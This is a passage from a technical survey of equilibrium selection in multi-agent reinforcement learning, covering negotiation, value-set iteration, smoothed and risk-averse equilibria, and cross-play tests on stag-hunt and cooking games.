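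The algorithm must still find the optimal joint actions from noisy data. It treats a joint action as optimal if its estimated value is within a tolerance of the best estimate. The tolerance shrinks to zero, but more slowly than the estimation errors, so it eventually excludes every suboptimal action while still including all the tied optimal ones. From then on, all the players have the same virtual game.

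Wang and Sandholm prove that their algorithm leads players to an optimal equilibrium with probability 1 in any common-payoff Markov game. All players must run the algorithm, see one another's actions, and keep exploring every joint action at a rate that falls to zero. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* presents an algorithm in which each player observes only the state, its own actions and its own costs. A fast process evaluates the current policies while a slower process searches for better ones.

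The virtual game cannot resolve conflicts of interest. No joint action at the doorway is best for both robots, so there is none that both would mark with a 1.

### Negotiating over equilibria

In the finite-horizon algorithm of Kearns and colleagues, one selector picks an equilibrium at each state and time and passes it to every player. Burkov and Chaib-draa replace this central selector with communication between the players. Their planner, FiniteVIcom, needs a known model of the game and works backwards from the last step. For each stage game, it does the following:

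1. Each player computes some of the equilibria, using any solver.
2. The players repeatedly announce one equilibrium each. If all announce the same one, each counts its payoff in that equilibrium as its reward for the round. Otherwise, all count zero.
3. When the announcements settle on one equilibrium, the players adopt its strategies and use its payoffs in the backup for the preceding step.

In games with negative payoffs, the reward for a mismatch is the lowest payoff the player could receive, because a reward of zero could be better than an equilibrium payoff.

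Different solvers may return sets of equilibria that do not overlap. A player can therefore add an equilibrium that another player announces to its own set, after checking that no player gains by deviating and that no equilibrium it already knows is better for everyone. Checking a proposed equilibrium is much easier than finding one, since it only requires comparing each player's payoff with what that player's other actions would earn.

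The announcements themselves form a game, which Burkov and Chaib-draa call the communication game. At the doorway, both robots discard the equilibrium worth 5 to each, because both prefer either of the other two. This leaves a game with the following payoffs.

| | Robot 2 announces "robot 1 first" | Robot 2 announces "robot 2 first" |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 announces "robot 1 first" | 10, 6 | 0, 0 |
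| Robot 1 announces "robot 2 first" | 0, 0 | 6, 10 |

The robots still prefer different equilibria, but a mismatch now leads only to another round of messages instead of a collision. They could also randomise, and each would then average 3.75. Burkov and Chaib-draa prove that every player does worse in such a mixture than in any of the equilibria it mixes. They also prove that adaptive play, the rule used in optimal adaptive learning, always converges to a single equilibrium of the communication game. FiniteVIcom then returns a Nash equilibrium of the whole finite-horizon game.

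The guarantee requires all players to negotiate in a way that converges. If robot 1 always announces "robot 1 first", robot 2's best reply is to agree, but if each robot always announces itself first, they never agree. Burkov and Chaib-draa also assume that communication is free and reliable, and they leave open how the planner scales to larger games.

In tests on Hu and Wellman's first grid game, FiniteVIcom found an equilibrium every time, even when some equilibria were randomly withheld from each player. At the first move, the robots settled on each of the three available equilibria about a third of the time. The probabilities of the ten complete plans ranged from 5.4% to 16.7%, because some first moves begin fewer plans than others. Agreement within a run therefore doesn't ensure the same behaviour when planning is repeated. All ten plans are equally good for both robots, so the experiment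 tests whether they can agree when their interests don't conflict.

### Does a shared selector assume away the problem?

Shoham and colleagues argue that assuming an oracle that picks the equilibrium "merely sweeps the problem under the rug". They also argue that, unlike with a minimax strategy, a player has no reason to use a Nash strategy until the other players are using theirs.

Burkov and Chaib-draa add that a central selector has to decide what is good for players with conflicting preferences. In the doorway example, one selector gives an extra 4 to robot 1 and another gives it to robot 2, and the payoffs give no reason to prefer either choice.

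Learners can settle on the same equilibrium if a single designer controls all the players. A company that owns both warehouse robots, for example, can install the same tie-break in each. Shoham and colleagues describe a research programme of this kind, in which a designer gives every agent a learning procedure that leads to good joint behaviour. But they note that equilibrium then has no role, because the agents can't deviate from their instructions. In a prisoner's dilemma, such a designer could instruct both players to cooperate.

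The reply therefore justifies a shared selector but weakens the case for selecting an equilibrium. In common-payoff games this doesn't matter, because the best joint action is an equilibrium. In other games, a shared equilibrium selector makes the most sense when someone can recommend behaviour but cannot enforce it. For example, a port authority might publish rules for ships that their owners can reprogram.

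### Keeping every attainable payoff

*Value-Set Iteration* (Gan and Majumdar, 2025) uses a coordinator of this kind. At each step, the coordinator privately recommends an action to each player, and the players may disobey. The coordinator has its own reward, and the goal is to find the correlated equilibrium that gives it the highest total. For every state, the algorithm keeps the set of all payoffs that some correlated equilibrium can produce from there, rather than selecting an equilibrium in each stage game.

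The corridor example shows why this helps. Suppose robot 1 can take the detour worth 7, and the coordinator wants both robots to approach the doorway. If a fair coin decides who goes first at the doorway, approaching is worth only 6.76 to robot 1, so it takes the detour. If the coordinator instead lets robot 1 go first with probability p, robot 1 expects 6 + 4p at the doorway, and approaching is worth 1 + 0.72(6 + 4p). At p = 7/12 this equals 7, so robot 1 is willing to approach, and approaching is worth 6.52 to robot 2. An egalitarian selector at the doorway would have chosen p = 1/2, because the detour is not part of that stage game.

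A payoff belongs to a state's set if the coordinator can choose a distribution over recommendations for the current step, and a continuation payoff for every possible next state, such that:

- the immediate rewards plus the discounted continuation payoffs average to that payoff;
- no player gains by disobeying its current recommendation;
- each continuation payoff is in the set for the next state.

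The continuation may depend on both the coordinator's recommendations and the players' actions, so the coordinator can punish a player who disobeys by switching to an equilibrium that is worse for that player. Such threats make more payoffs attainable than stationary policies allow.

#### Why it converges without a contraction

Gan and Majumdar illustrate the problem with a game that continues only while both players cooperate. In a version with simple numbers, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other player loses 1. With a discount factor of 2/3, cooperating forever is worth 3 to each player, while defecting against a cooperator is worth 2, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

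Backward induction never finds this equilibrium. Defecting is better in the last step, so the players defect there, which leaves no reason to cooperate in the step before, and so on. The result is 0 however long the horizon is. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium of the endless game, but a much worse one.

Value-set iteration avoids this by starting with a set that is too large. Suppose the initial set allows each player a payoff of up to 6. Cooperating now and receiving 6 afterwards would be worth 1 + ⅔ × 6 = 5. The next rounds reduce the maximum to 4.33 and then 3.89, approaching 3. If the initial set contains only 0, then cooperating is worth 1 and defecting against a cooperator is worth 2, so the set never grows. The update therefore has at least two fixed points, so it cannot be a contraction, which can have only one.

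Gan and Majumdar rely on a different property, monotonicity. If one collection of sets contains another, it still does after both are updated, because adding continuation payoffs never rules out a current payoff. The algorithm starts with a box that contains every conceivable payoff. The first update gives sets inside the box, and by monotonicity, every later update gives sets inside the previous ones. The sets can only shrink, so they can't cycle as single values can.

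The update is monotone, and the sets of attainable payoffs are a fixed point of it that lies inside the initial box, so no round removes an attainable payoff. Gan and Majumdar prove that the shrinking sets converge to exactly the sets of attainable payoffs, which are never empty.

The coordinator can attain every surviving payoff by splitting it into recommendations for now and continuation payoffs for later, then splitting the continuation payoff that applies in the next state, and so on. Discounting shrinks the remainder toward zero. The coordinator can do these calculations during play, so it doesn't have to write down a policy for every possible history.

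#### What it costs

Exact convergence may take infinitely many rounds. The practical version allows players to gain up to δ by disobeying and guarantees that the coordinator gets at most ε less than in the best exact correlated equilibrium. It rounds each set outward to a grid of spacing

ξ = (1 − γ) × min(ε, δ/2),

with payoffs scaled so that totals lie between −½ and ½. Rounding outward ensures that the algorithm never discards an attainable payoff. Every round before the last removes at least one grid point from some state's set, so with n players and |S| states, the algorithm stops within

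|S| × (1/ξ + 2)^(n+1)

rounds. The exponent is n + 1 because the coordinator also has a payoff. With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the spacing is 0.005, and the limit is about 8 million rounds per state for two players and 1.7 billion for three. These are worst-case limits, but each round also involves solving linear programs for many grid points.

For games where only a few players act in each state, Gan and Majumdar reduce the dependence on the number of players to a polynomial. Their method tracks recent states and ignores errors in the payoffs of players who haven't acted for a long time, since discounting makes those errors small. With the same settings, it has to track more than 60 past states, and the limit on rounds grows as the number of states raised to a power above 60. This is polynomial for fixed γ, ε and δ, but far too large for practical use.

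Some tolerance for disobedience is unavoidable. The best equilibrium may require irrational probabilities, and Gan and Majumdar construct games in which the coordinator loses everything it could have gained if fractions replace them. They also prove that without any tolerance, finding a solution within even a constant factor of the best is NP-hard. Restricting the coordinator to stationary policies doesn't make the problem easier, since finding a near-optimal stationary correlated equilibrium is NP-hard even with small tolerances and only two players.

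Iterating on sets of payoffs predates Gan and Majumdar's work. They credit Murray and Gordon with an exact version from 2007, and later researchers with approximations that stop in finite time. Gan and Majumdar add proofs of which approximations work and how much computation they need.

Value-set iteration requires a known model of the game and a coordinator with a private channel to every player. The coordinator must still pick a payoff from the starting state's set, and its own reward determines which is best. If its reward is the robots' combined payoff, every way of sharing the doorway is equally good, as under the utilitarian selector, and two coordinators may again choose differently.

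## Smoothing the equilibrium map

Value-set iteration avoids choosing an equilibrium by keeping every attainable payoff. Smoothing methods instead change the definition of an equilibrium. With enough smoothing, each stage game has only one equilibrium, which changes gradually with the payoffs.

### Smooth responses

A best response is discontinuous because the slightest advantage makes a player choose an action with certainty. In a logit response, the probability of an action rises gradually with its expected payoff u(a):

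π(a) = exp(λu(a)) / Σ exp(λu(b))

The sum runs over all the player's actions b. The precision λ determines how sharply the player responds to differences in payoff. With λ = 0 every action is equally likely, and as λ grows the response approaches a best response. With two actions, the player chooses the better one with probability 1/(1 + exp(−λΔ)), where Δ is its payoff advantage over the other. At λ = 1, this probability is 73% for an advantage of 1 and 95% for an advantage of 3.

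In a logit quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, every player's strategy is a logit response to the others' strategies.

In the parking game, robot 1's advantage from bay A is δ, and its probability of choosing that bay now rises smoothly as δ passes zero. Robot 2's value falls from 1 to 0, changing at most λ/4 times as fast as δ. At λ = 10, an error of 0.001 in δ changes robot 2's value by at most 0.0025, whereas without smoothing it could change the value by 1. Robot 1 sometimes picks the worse bay, which lowers its average payoff by at most 0.28/λ, or 0.028 at λ = 10.

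The logit response is also the strategy π that maximises the player's expected payoff plus an entropy bonus H(π)/λ, where H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a). A smoothed equilibrium is therefore an exact equilibrium of the game in which each player's payoff includes this bonus. For a player with n actions the bonus is at most (log n)/λ, so the player can gain no more than this by deviating in the original stage game.

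### The uniqueness threshold

Smoothing removes the jumps in the parking game at every precision, because only one player has a choice. When two players have choices, each player's randomness affects the other's incentives, and weak smoothing can leave several equilibria.

Consider the coordination game in which both players get 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. If the other player chooses action 1 with probability p, action 1 earns p and action 2 earns 1 − p. The advantage of action 1 is 2p − 1. Both players must use the same p in equilibrium, because a player who expects action 1 more often also chooses it more often. So p must satisfy

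p = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(2p − 1))).

One solution is always p = ½, where the right-hand side, an S-shaped curve, has slope λ/2. When λ ≤ 2, the slope is at most 1 and the curve meets the line p only at that point, so the equilibrium is unique. When λ > 2, the curve is steeper than the line there and crosses it twice more, so there are three equilibria.

| Precision λ | Equilibrium values of p | Highest equilibrium payoff |
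|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 2.5 | 0.145, 0.5, 0.855 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.071, 0.5, 0.929 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.021, 0.5, 0.979 | 0.96 |

Above the threshold, the selection problem returns. Suppose the payoff for matching on action 2 is α instead of 1, and a selector picks the better equilibrium. At λ = 3, p still jumps from 0.929 to 0.071 as α passes 1. Below the threshold, p does not jump, but it can still be very sensitive to α. At α = 1, p changes λ/(4(2 − λ)) times as fast as α. This factor is 0.25 at λ = 1, 4.75 at λ = 1.9 and about 50 at λ = 1.99.

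Gonzales and colleagues state that the quantal response equilibrium is unique in every finite game at any precision. The coordination game is a counterexample.

Making the equilibrium unique can also lower the players' payoffs, which the bound on exploitability does not measure. Swapping the names of the two actions leaves the coordination game unchanged, so it must also leave a unique equilibrium unchanged. Each player therefore chooses each action half the time, and they match only half the time. This happens under any smoothing method that treats the actions alike and makes the equilibrium unique. Similarly, at the doorway the logit equilibrium is unique only for λ up to 1/3, and in that range it is the earlier coin-tossing equilibrium, which is worth 5 to each robot. Taking turns would earn each of them 8.

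A designer can break the symmetry with a reference policy ρ, making the probability of each action proportional to ρ(a) exp(λu(a)). If both players' reference policies put 90% on action 1, then at λ = 1 the only equilibrium has p = 0.957 and they match 92% of the time. The coordination then comes from the reference policy, which both players must share before they start.

### Larger continuation payoffs

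If matching pays M instead of 1, the advantage of action 1 is M(2p − 1) and the threshold falls to λ = 2/M. In a Markov game, M includes the value of later play, so a precision below the threshold for the immediate rewards may be above the threshold for the stage game.

Suppose that matching earns each player 1 and lets the same game continue, while a mismatch ends it. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a continuation value of V, matching pays 1 + 0.9V. The threshold is 2 if V = 0, but only 0.2 if V = 10. (If the game continued whatever the players did, the continuation value would add the same amount to every cell and the threshold would stay at 2.)

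Value iteration at λ = 1 can then converge to two different values, depending on the initial guess. From V = 0, each stage game has only the coin-tossing equilibrium, and the value rises to V = ½(1 + 0.9V), or 0.91. The payoff for matching is then 1.82, so the equilibrium is still unique. From V = 10, there are three equilibria. With a selector that picks the best one, the players almost always match, and the value settles at 9.99. Both runs use the same game, precision and selector.

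### Adding risk aversion

Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024), in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, combine smooth responses with players who dislike uncertainty about what the others will do. In the two-player version, a player with payoff table R who expects the other player to use strategy y chooses the strategy x that maximises

min over p of [ xRp + D(p, y) ] + H(x)/λ.

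An imaginary adversary replaces the other player's strategy y with a worse one, p, but the penalty D discourages large changes. A joint strategy in which every player responds to such an adversary is a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium.

A common penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, divided by a risk-aversion coefficient τ that is higher for more cautious players. The player then values an uncertain payoff u at −(1/τ) log E[exp(−τu)], where E is the average over the other player's actions.

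In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 2 and 0, suppose the other hunter goes for the stag 80% of the time. Hunting stag then earns 3.2 on average, while hunting hare earns 2 for certain. At τ = 1, hunting stag is worth 1.54 to the cautious player. The adversary lowers the probability that the other hunter goes for the stag from 80% to 7%, which reduces the expected payoff to 0.27, and the penalty adds back 1.27. The player therefore prefers always hunting hare to always hunting stag.

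Players in this model are averse to the other player's randomness but not to their own. If they were also averse to their own, an equilibrium might not exist.

Mazumdar and colleagues' main result is a condition under which simple learning algorithms can find such an equilibrium efficiently. The condition compares the players' risk aversion with their randomness and does not involve the payoffs. Each player and its adversary have exactly opposite interests in the payoff table, so the payoffs cancel when the proof adds their objectives. Risk aversion is essential because the randomness required for ordinary quantal response equilibria depends on the game. Mazumdar and colleagues note that their condition alone does not guarantee a unique equilibrium.

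In the coordination game with a matching payoff M of 1, adding risk aversion through the Kullback–Leibler penalty with τ = 1 raises the highest precision with a unique equilibrium from 2 to about 3.6. With this penalty, the equilibrium is unique for every M exactly when τ is at least λ. Without risk aversion, no positive precision guarantees a unique equilibrium for every M. However, the players still match only half the time in the unique equilibrium.

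Mazumdar and colleagues also test the concept on 13 two-player games from laboratory experiments. For each game, they find settings within the tractable range that reproduce people's average play to within 1%. Since they choose the settings after seeing the data, the fit shows that the concept is flexible, but not that it can predict play in a new game.

### Conditions for a stable policy

*Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (Zhang and Mazumdar, 2025) gives a stronger condition that guarantees both uniqueness and stability. The paper treats the two adversaries as extra players, making a four-player game. Each player's strategy also appears in the other player's penalty, so the players can influence each other through the penalties. The four-player game is strongly monotone if the curvature of the penalties and randomness terms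 outweighs that influence by some margin α > 0. The payoffs cancel again, so a designer can check the condition before knowing them.

If it holds, the equilibrium is unique. An error of e in the payoffs moves the two players' strategies by a combined Euclidean distance of at most

2(√n₁ + √n₂)e/α,

where n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of actions. For example, let the penalty be half the squared distance between p and y, and let the randomness term be the entropy with λ = 1. The condition then holds with α = ½. With two actions each, a payoff error of 0.001 moves the strategies by at most 0.011.

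Gonzales and colleagues state a similar bound for any number of players, but its constant depends only on the curvature of each player's own objective, which isn't enough. As λ approaches 2 in the coordination game, the curvature of each player's entropy term stays at least ½, yet the policy's sensitivity grows without limit. A small amount of risk aversion moves the threshold slightly but doesn't remove the problem. Gonzales and colleagues describe the risk-averse equilibrium as unique by construction, but they assume uniqueness in their detailed stability analysis. The bound holds under a condition like Zhang and Mazumdar's.

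### RQRE-OVI

Gonzales and colleagues use risk-averse quantal response equilibria in an algorithm called RQRE-OVI (risk-sensitive quantal response equilibrium with optimistic value iteration). It keeps the regressions and exploration bonuses of NQOVI, the linear-function version of Nash Q-learning, but finds an approximate risk-averse quantal response equilibrium of each stage game instead of a Nash equilibrium. The values it backs up include the penalty and the randomness term, and it can also make the players averse to uncertainty about the next state.

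Finding this equilibrium does not require a Nash solver. When the stage game is strongly monotone, the error of a standard iterative method shrinks by a constant factor in each round. A larger risk parameter means more caution in the paper's definitions but less in its experiments. The effect of raising the rationality parameter also reverses within the paper, so the reported settings for both parameters are easy to misread.

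The regret bound over K episodes of H steps, with d features, is roughly

L_env B √(Kd³H³) + KH × (approximation error).

L_env measures how much the treatment of environmental risk can magnify errors, and equals 1 when players are neutral to that risk. B is the largest possible value including the randomness bonus, and equals H(1 + (log n)/λ) for n actions and precision λ. The leading term is the same as for the Nash version at high precision and grows as precision falls. With two actions, λ = 1 multiplies the number of episodes needed by about 2.9, and λ = 0.1 multiplies it by about 63.

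The remaining term grows in proportion to the number of episodes, K, so running more episodes does not reduce its contribution to average regret. With ten steps and a combined approximation error of 0.01, average regret can stay at 0.1. Strong aversion to environmental risk can make the approximation error very large, because the estimate depends on exponentials of the values. In a ten-step game with two actions and λ = 1, the worst-case sampling error includes a factor of more than 20 million when the risk-aversion coefficient is 1. The factor is about 46 when the coefficient is about 0.06, the value that minimises the bound.

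The proof has the same gap as the NQOVI proof, since its count of the possible value functions assumes fixed policies. But a valid stability bound would make the gap much easier to close, because similar weights would then produce similar values.

Regret here measures the gains from deviating in the altered game, which includes the risk penalties and randomness bonuses, so low regret does not mean low exploitability in the original game. The cautious hunter may be at an exact equilibrium of the altered game while giving up expected reward in the original game.

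### Convergence without a last step

RQRE-OVI plans over a fixed number of steps, so its backup doesn't have to be a contraction. With an infinite horizon, smoothing has to limit how much each backup magnifies errors.

A crude sufficient condition follows from splitting the change in value into two parts. Suppose no payoff exceeds B in absolute value, and an error of e in the payoffs changes the joint-action probabilities by a total of at most Le. If the policy stayed fixed, the error would change a player's expected payoff by at most e. The change in policy adds at most B × Le. After discounting, the error is at most γ(1 + BL)e, so the backup is a contraction if

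γ(1 + BL) < 1.

At γ = 0.9 this requires BL to be below 1/9. With rewards between 0 and 1, B can be as large as 10, in which case L must be below 1/90. For one player making a logit choice between two actions, L equals λ. At λ = 1/90, if one action is worth 10 more than the other, the player chooses it only 53% of the time. Convergence is unsurprising when behaviour is this close to random, and the resulting policy is of little use.

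Low exploitability requires far less smoothing than guaranteed convergence does. If the values include the entropy bonus, a player can gain at most (log n)/(λ(1 − γ)) in total by deviating. To guarantee a gain of at most 0.5 with two actions and γ = 0.9, λ must be at least about 14, roughly 1,250 times the limit for guaranteed convergence.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it is especially conservative for a single player. The Boltzmann average of the action values can expand differences between them, but adding the entropy bonus gives (1/λ) log Σ exp(λu(a)), which is non-expansive. For action values of 2 and 0 at λ = 1, this expression equals 2.13. Raising the 2 to 3 increases it by 0.92, compared with 1.10 for the Boltzmann average. The player's own policy is optimal for the entropy-regularized objective, so small changes in that policy have almost no effect on the value.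 In a general-sum game, changes in the other players' policies can still affect it.

#### The two-state game again

The turn-taking game of Zinkevich and colleagues shows that a unique, smooth equilibrium does not guarantee convergence. If both players use logit responses and the values count only the rewards, the whole game has exactly one stationary smoothed equilibrium at every precision, and so does each stage game.

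The crude condition guarantees convergence only for λ below 1/36, but value iteration from zero also converges at λ = 1. Player 1 then sends with probability 0.49 and player 2 with 0.43, compared with 2/3 and 5/12 at the Nash equilibrium. A player can gain at most about 0.49 by deviating in the original game, whereas without smoothing one of the players could always gain at least 1.14.

Higher precision brings the smoothed equilibrium closer to the Nash equilibrium, but above a precision of about 1.8, value iteration no longer converges to the smoothed equilibrium. A small error in the values then grows with each round, as it does without smoothing. Exploitability is still about 0.36 at this threshold, and reducing it further would require another way of finding the equilibrium, such as updating the policy more slowly.

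#### A contraction theorem with conflicting assumptions

Zhang and Mazumdar give a more refined condition for two players. Suppose the penalty changes by at most C times the distance that the other player's strategy moves. Their backup is a contraction, they state, if

γ ≤ α/(α + 2C(√n₁ + √n₂)).

The size of the payoffs does not appear, because the proof can account for changes in the other player's strategy through the penalty alone. However, the theorem requires the penalty to be both a metric and strongly convex, which is impossible. Under a metric, the penalty for a direct move is never larger than the total for two shorter moves to the same point, but strong convexity makes the total for two half-moves smaller than the penalty for one full move. With a squared distance, for instance, the penalty is 1 for a move of 1 and ¼ for each of two moves of ½.

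The proof works without the metric assumption, since it only needs the penalty to change gradually with the other player's strategy. But it covers only a very narrow range of discount factors. Suppose the penalty is never negative, and is zero when the adversary copies the other player. The penalty for moving a distance d is then at least αd²/2 by strong convexity, and at most Cd because it changes gradually. Two pure strategies are √2 apart, so α can be at most √2 × C. Even with two actions per player, γ can then be at most 0.2, so a reward three steps away counts for less than 1% of an immediate one.

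The theorem therefore does not support Zhang and Mazumdar's claim that their algorithm converges in all discounted two-player Markov games. They call the algorithm Q-learning, but each update applies the full backup, which requires the transition probabilities.

### Zero-sum games

In zero-sum games, even slight smoothing makes the equilibrium unique, because the two players' payoffs cancel and leave no cross-player influence for the penalties to outweigh. Ma and colleagues, for example, add a strongly convex penalty. If its curvature is at least κ, the equilibrium moves by at most 1/κ times a change in the payoffs.

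The value of an entropy-regularised zero-sum game is also non-expansive. The earlier proof, which pairs strategies from two tables, still works because the entropy terms are the same for both tables. Smoothed value iteration therefore converges for every discount factor below 1. Its limit differs from the true values by at most (log n)/(λ(1 − γ)), where n is the larger of the two players' numbers of actions.

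*Learning Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games via Entropy-Regularized Policy Approximation* (Guan, Zhang and Tsiotras, 2020) uses entropy mainly to save computation. It starts from two-agent Soft-Q, an existing method that replaces minimax-Q's linear programs with formulas. Soft-Q takes a soft minimum over player 2's replies to each of player 1's actions, and player 1 then responds softly to the resulting values. This method is fast but treats player 2 as if it could see player 1's action before replying.

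The difference can be large. If the rows of player 1's payoff table are (2, −1) and (−1, 1), the true value is 0.2, but with uniform reference policies and a precision of 10, the formulas give −0.93. Raising the precision further moves the result toward −1, the most player 1 could guarantee if player 2 really moved second.

Guan and colleagues correct this by keeping a standard Q-table alongside the soft one. The algorithm periodically solves the standard table for Nash policies and uses them as the reference policies for the soft formulas. It also gradually lowers the precision, which pulls the soft policies towards these references. Guan and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a Nash equilibrium under regularity assumptions when the game is known. The learning version saves time by solving linear programs only occasionally.

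### Language-model agents

In *DICE*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) apply entropy regularisation to teams of language models. One agent may expect to divide a task into parts while another expects to debate and merge complete answers. Either convention can work, but a team that mixes them may fail. Xie and colleagues argue that most systems specify what information the agents share but not which convention they should follow. The team can then oscillate between conventions or drift from one to another during training.

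Their model is a Markov game in which agents have private histories and share a public record, such as a chat. They define a heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium, in which randomness can differ between agents and states. This equilibrium is unique if the curvature from the entropy terms outweighs the agents' influence on one another, which is the same kind of condition as λ ≤ 2 in the coordination game. Under further smoothness assumptions, the error in their learning updates shrinks by a constant factor per step.

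There are two versions of the method:

- DICE-PC leaves the language models unchanged. It learns probabilities over a limited set of actions that control their prompts.
- DICE-FT trains a small number of the models' parameters and applies different amounts of regularisation to different types of token.

Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the uniqueness condition can be conservative for large language models, so they use it mainly as a design principle and watch for signs of instability during runs. Good benchmark results therefore do not show that a team has only one stable convention. If two conventions were equally good and the game were symmetric between them, the agents would choose between them at random in a unique equilibrium. To settle on one reliably, the agents need something that favours it, such as a difference in rewards or a shared starting policy.

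## Tests with perturbed and unfamiliar partners

A shared starting policy or a difference in rewards may be enough to make agents settle on the same convention every time, but one successful training run can't show this. An experimenter has to repeat the training, change the partners and measure how the payoffs change.

### Retraining, swapping and disturbing

The basic experiment is to train the same algorithm several times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values and the random draws during training. Let J(i, j) be the players' total payoff when player 1 comes from run i and player 2 from run j. The self-play score is the average of J(i, i), and the cross-play score is the average of J(i, j) over pairs of different runs. For the two doorway runs whose selectors favour different robots, J is as follows.

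| | Robot 2 from run 1 | Robot 2 from run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 from run 1 | 16 | 0 |
| Robot 1 from run 2 | 8 | 16 |

The self-play score is 16 and the cross-play score is 4, a loss of 75%, although both runs have zero exploitability.

A small set of runs can miss an unusual convention. If one run in ten settles on such a convention, five runs will include no example of it 59% of the time, and it takes 22 runs to have a 90% chance of seeing one. Runs that use the same solver may also agree only because it breaks ties the same way each time, so it helps to pair policies from different algorithms as well.

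Another test keeps the trained partner but disturbs it. At each step, with probability δ, the partner takes an action other than its trained one. Gonzales and colleagues report retention, the learner's payoff with the disturbed partner divided by its payoff with the undisturbed one.

A policy with higher retention can still have a lower payoff. Suppose robot 1 has learned to go first at the doorway, and robot 2 wrongly goes 30% of the time. Robot 1's average payoff falls from 10 to 7, a retention of 70%. If robot 1 has instead learned to wait, and robot 2 wrongly waits 30% of the time, robot 1's average payoff falls from 6 to 5.4, a retention of 90%. The second policy looks more robust, but its average payoff is lower unless robot 2 errs at least half the time.

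| Test | What it can detect | What it leaves undetected |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing scores across seeds | Payoffs that vary from run to run | Incompatible conventions with equal payoffs |
| Cross-play | Conventions that don't fit together | Gains from deviating, or a poor convention common to all runs |
| Perturbed partner | Reliance on a partner acting exactly as trained | A partner that consistently follows another convention |
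| Exploitability | Gains from deviating alone | Differences between runs, and losses when a partner changes |

For example, if every run learns to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, cross-play is perfect, but each player could still gain by defecting.

Three studies from 2026 cover parts of this programme, and only some of their learners use equilibrium backups.

| Experiments | Equilibrium backup? | Training runs per method | Test |
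|---|---|---|---|
| Gonzales and colleagues | Yes (Nash, smoothed and risk-averse) | 1 | Perturbed partners, and partners from other algorithms |
| *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, Nash-Q | Yes | 5 | Search for profitable deviations |
| The same study, other learners | No | 5 | Search for profitable deviations |
| Xie and colleagues | No (smoothed policy updates) | 5 | Unfamiliar partners in a cooking game |

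None of them pairs policies from different runs of the same equilibrium-backup algorithm, which would be the most direct test for the doorway problem.

### A stag hunt on a grid

Gonzales and colleagues compare three algorithms that differ mainly in the equilibrium they compute for each stage game. NQOVI uses a Nash equilibrium, QRE-OVI uses a smoothed equilibrium, and RQRE-OVI adds risk aversion to the smoothed equilibrium. Each trains for 5,000 episodes.

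Their first environment is a stag hunt on a 9×9 grid, with hares near the starting points and stags in the corners. A player picks up an animal by walking over it. When two players carrying animals stand next to each other, either can trigger the payoffs of the earlier stag hunt (4 each for two stags, 2 each for two hares). Both players then return to the start with nothing and can hunt again. The episode ends after 75 steps.

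Risk aversion determined which equilibrium the players learned. In these experiments, a lower τ means more risk aversion. Agents with τ of 0.5 or more settled on stag, with a team return near 60, and agents with τ of 0.05 or less settled on hare, with a team return near 20. NQOVI and QRE-OVI agents earned returns between these and also learned to hunt mostly stag.

The bolder teams earned three times as much as the cautious teams, although two stags are worth only twice as much as two hares. The cautious teams must therefore have completed fewer hunts or mismatched more often, even though their prey was closer.

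In the perturbation test, the partner took one fixed action, such as moving in a set direction, with probability δ at each step. The most cautious agents kept most of their return at every value of δ. The stag hunters' returns fell sharply as δ rose, including those of the agents trained with NQOVI and QRE-OVI.

Gonzales and colleagues attribute the cautious agents' robustness to the hare equilibrium, and the payoff table supports this, since a hare carrier gets 2 whatever animal the other player carries. The hare carrier still needs its partner to turn up with an animal, so it isn't completely immune. But retention compares each agent only with itself. Even if a cautious agent lost nothing, a stag hunter would earn more unless it lost at least two thirds of its return. Neither policy is better at every noise level, so choosing between them requires an estimate of how unreliable the partner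 will be.

### Two cooks in a small kitchen

The second environment is Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks make onion soup. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a plate and deliver the dish within 100 steps. Each delivery gives both cooks a reward of 20, and intermediate tasks give smaller rewards. The kitchen is cramped, so the cooks have to divide the work and keep out of each other's way.

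With their usual partners, the smoothed methods, with or without risk aversion, did at least as well as NQOVI. It is unclear how much better they did, if at all, because the paper describes NQOVI's returns as "notably lower" in the text but as similar or slightly lower in the caption to its learning curves.

In the cooking task, when the partner deviated 30% of the time, moderately risk-averse agents kept 60 to 80% of their return. NQOVI, QRE-OVI and the less risk-averse versions of RQRE-OVI all kept less than 40%. This is a severe test, because at that noise level a partner completes ten steps in a row without a disturbance only about 3% of the time. It is also better evidence for risk aversion than the stag hunt, because the risk-averse agents started from a return at least as high as the Nash method's. Keeping a larger share of it therefore left them with a higher return.

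The cross-play test paired an RQRE-OVI agent with an NQOVI agent it had not trained with. In nearly all pairings, the RQRE-OVI agent earned at least as much as its partner, and with moderate risk aversion it earned two to three times as much. This held when the agents swapped roles.

This comparison is between the two members of a team, and it doesn't show that the team cooked well. Both cooks receive the same reward for a delivery, so any gap between them has to come from the intermediate steps. Suppose the pair makes D deliveries, and the two cooks earn a and b from intermediate steps. The first earns at least twice as much as the second only if

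20D + a ≥ 2(20D + b), which means a ≥ 20D + 2b.

The cook with the higher return therefore received at least as much reward from intermediate steps as from deliveries. One plausible explanation is that the cautious agent did most of the task while its partner contributed little. This ability would be useful with an unreliable partner, but it differs from coordinating with an unfamiliar one. Comparing the pair's total return with each agent's return alongside its usual partner would help to distinguish these two abilities.

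### Does smoothing explain the robustness?

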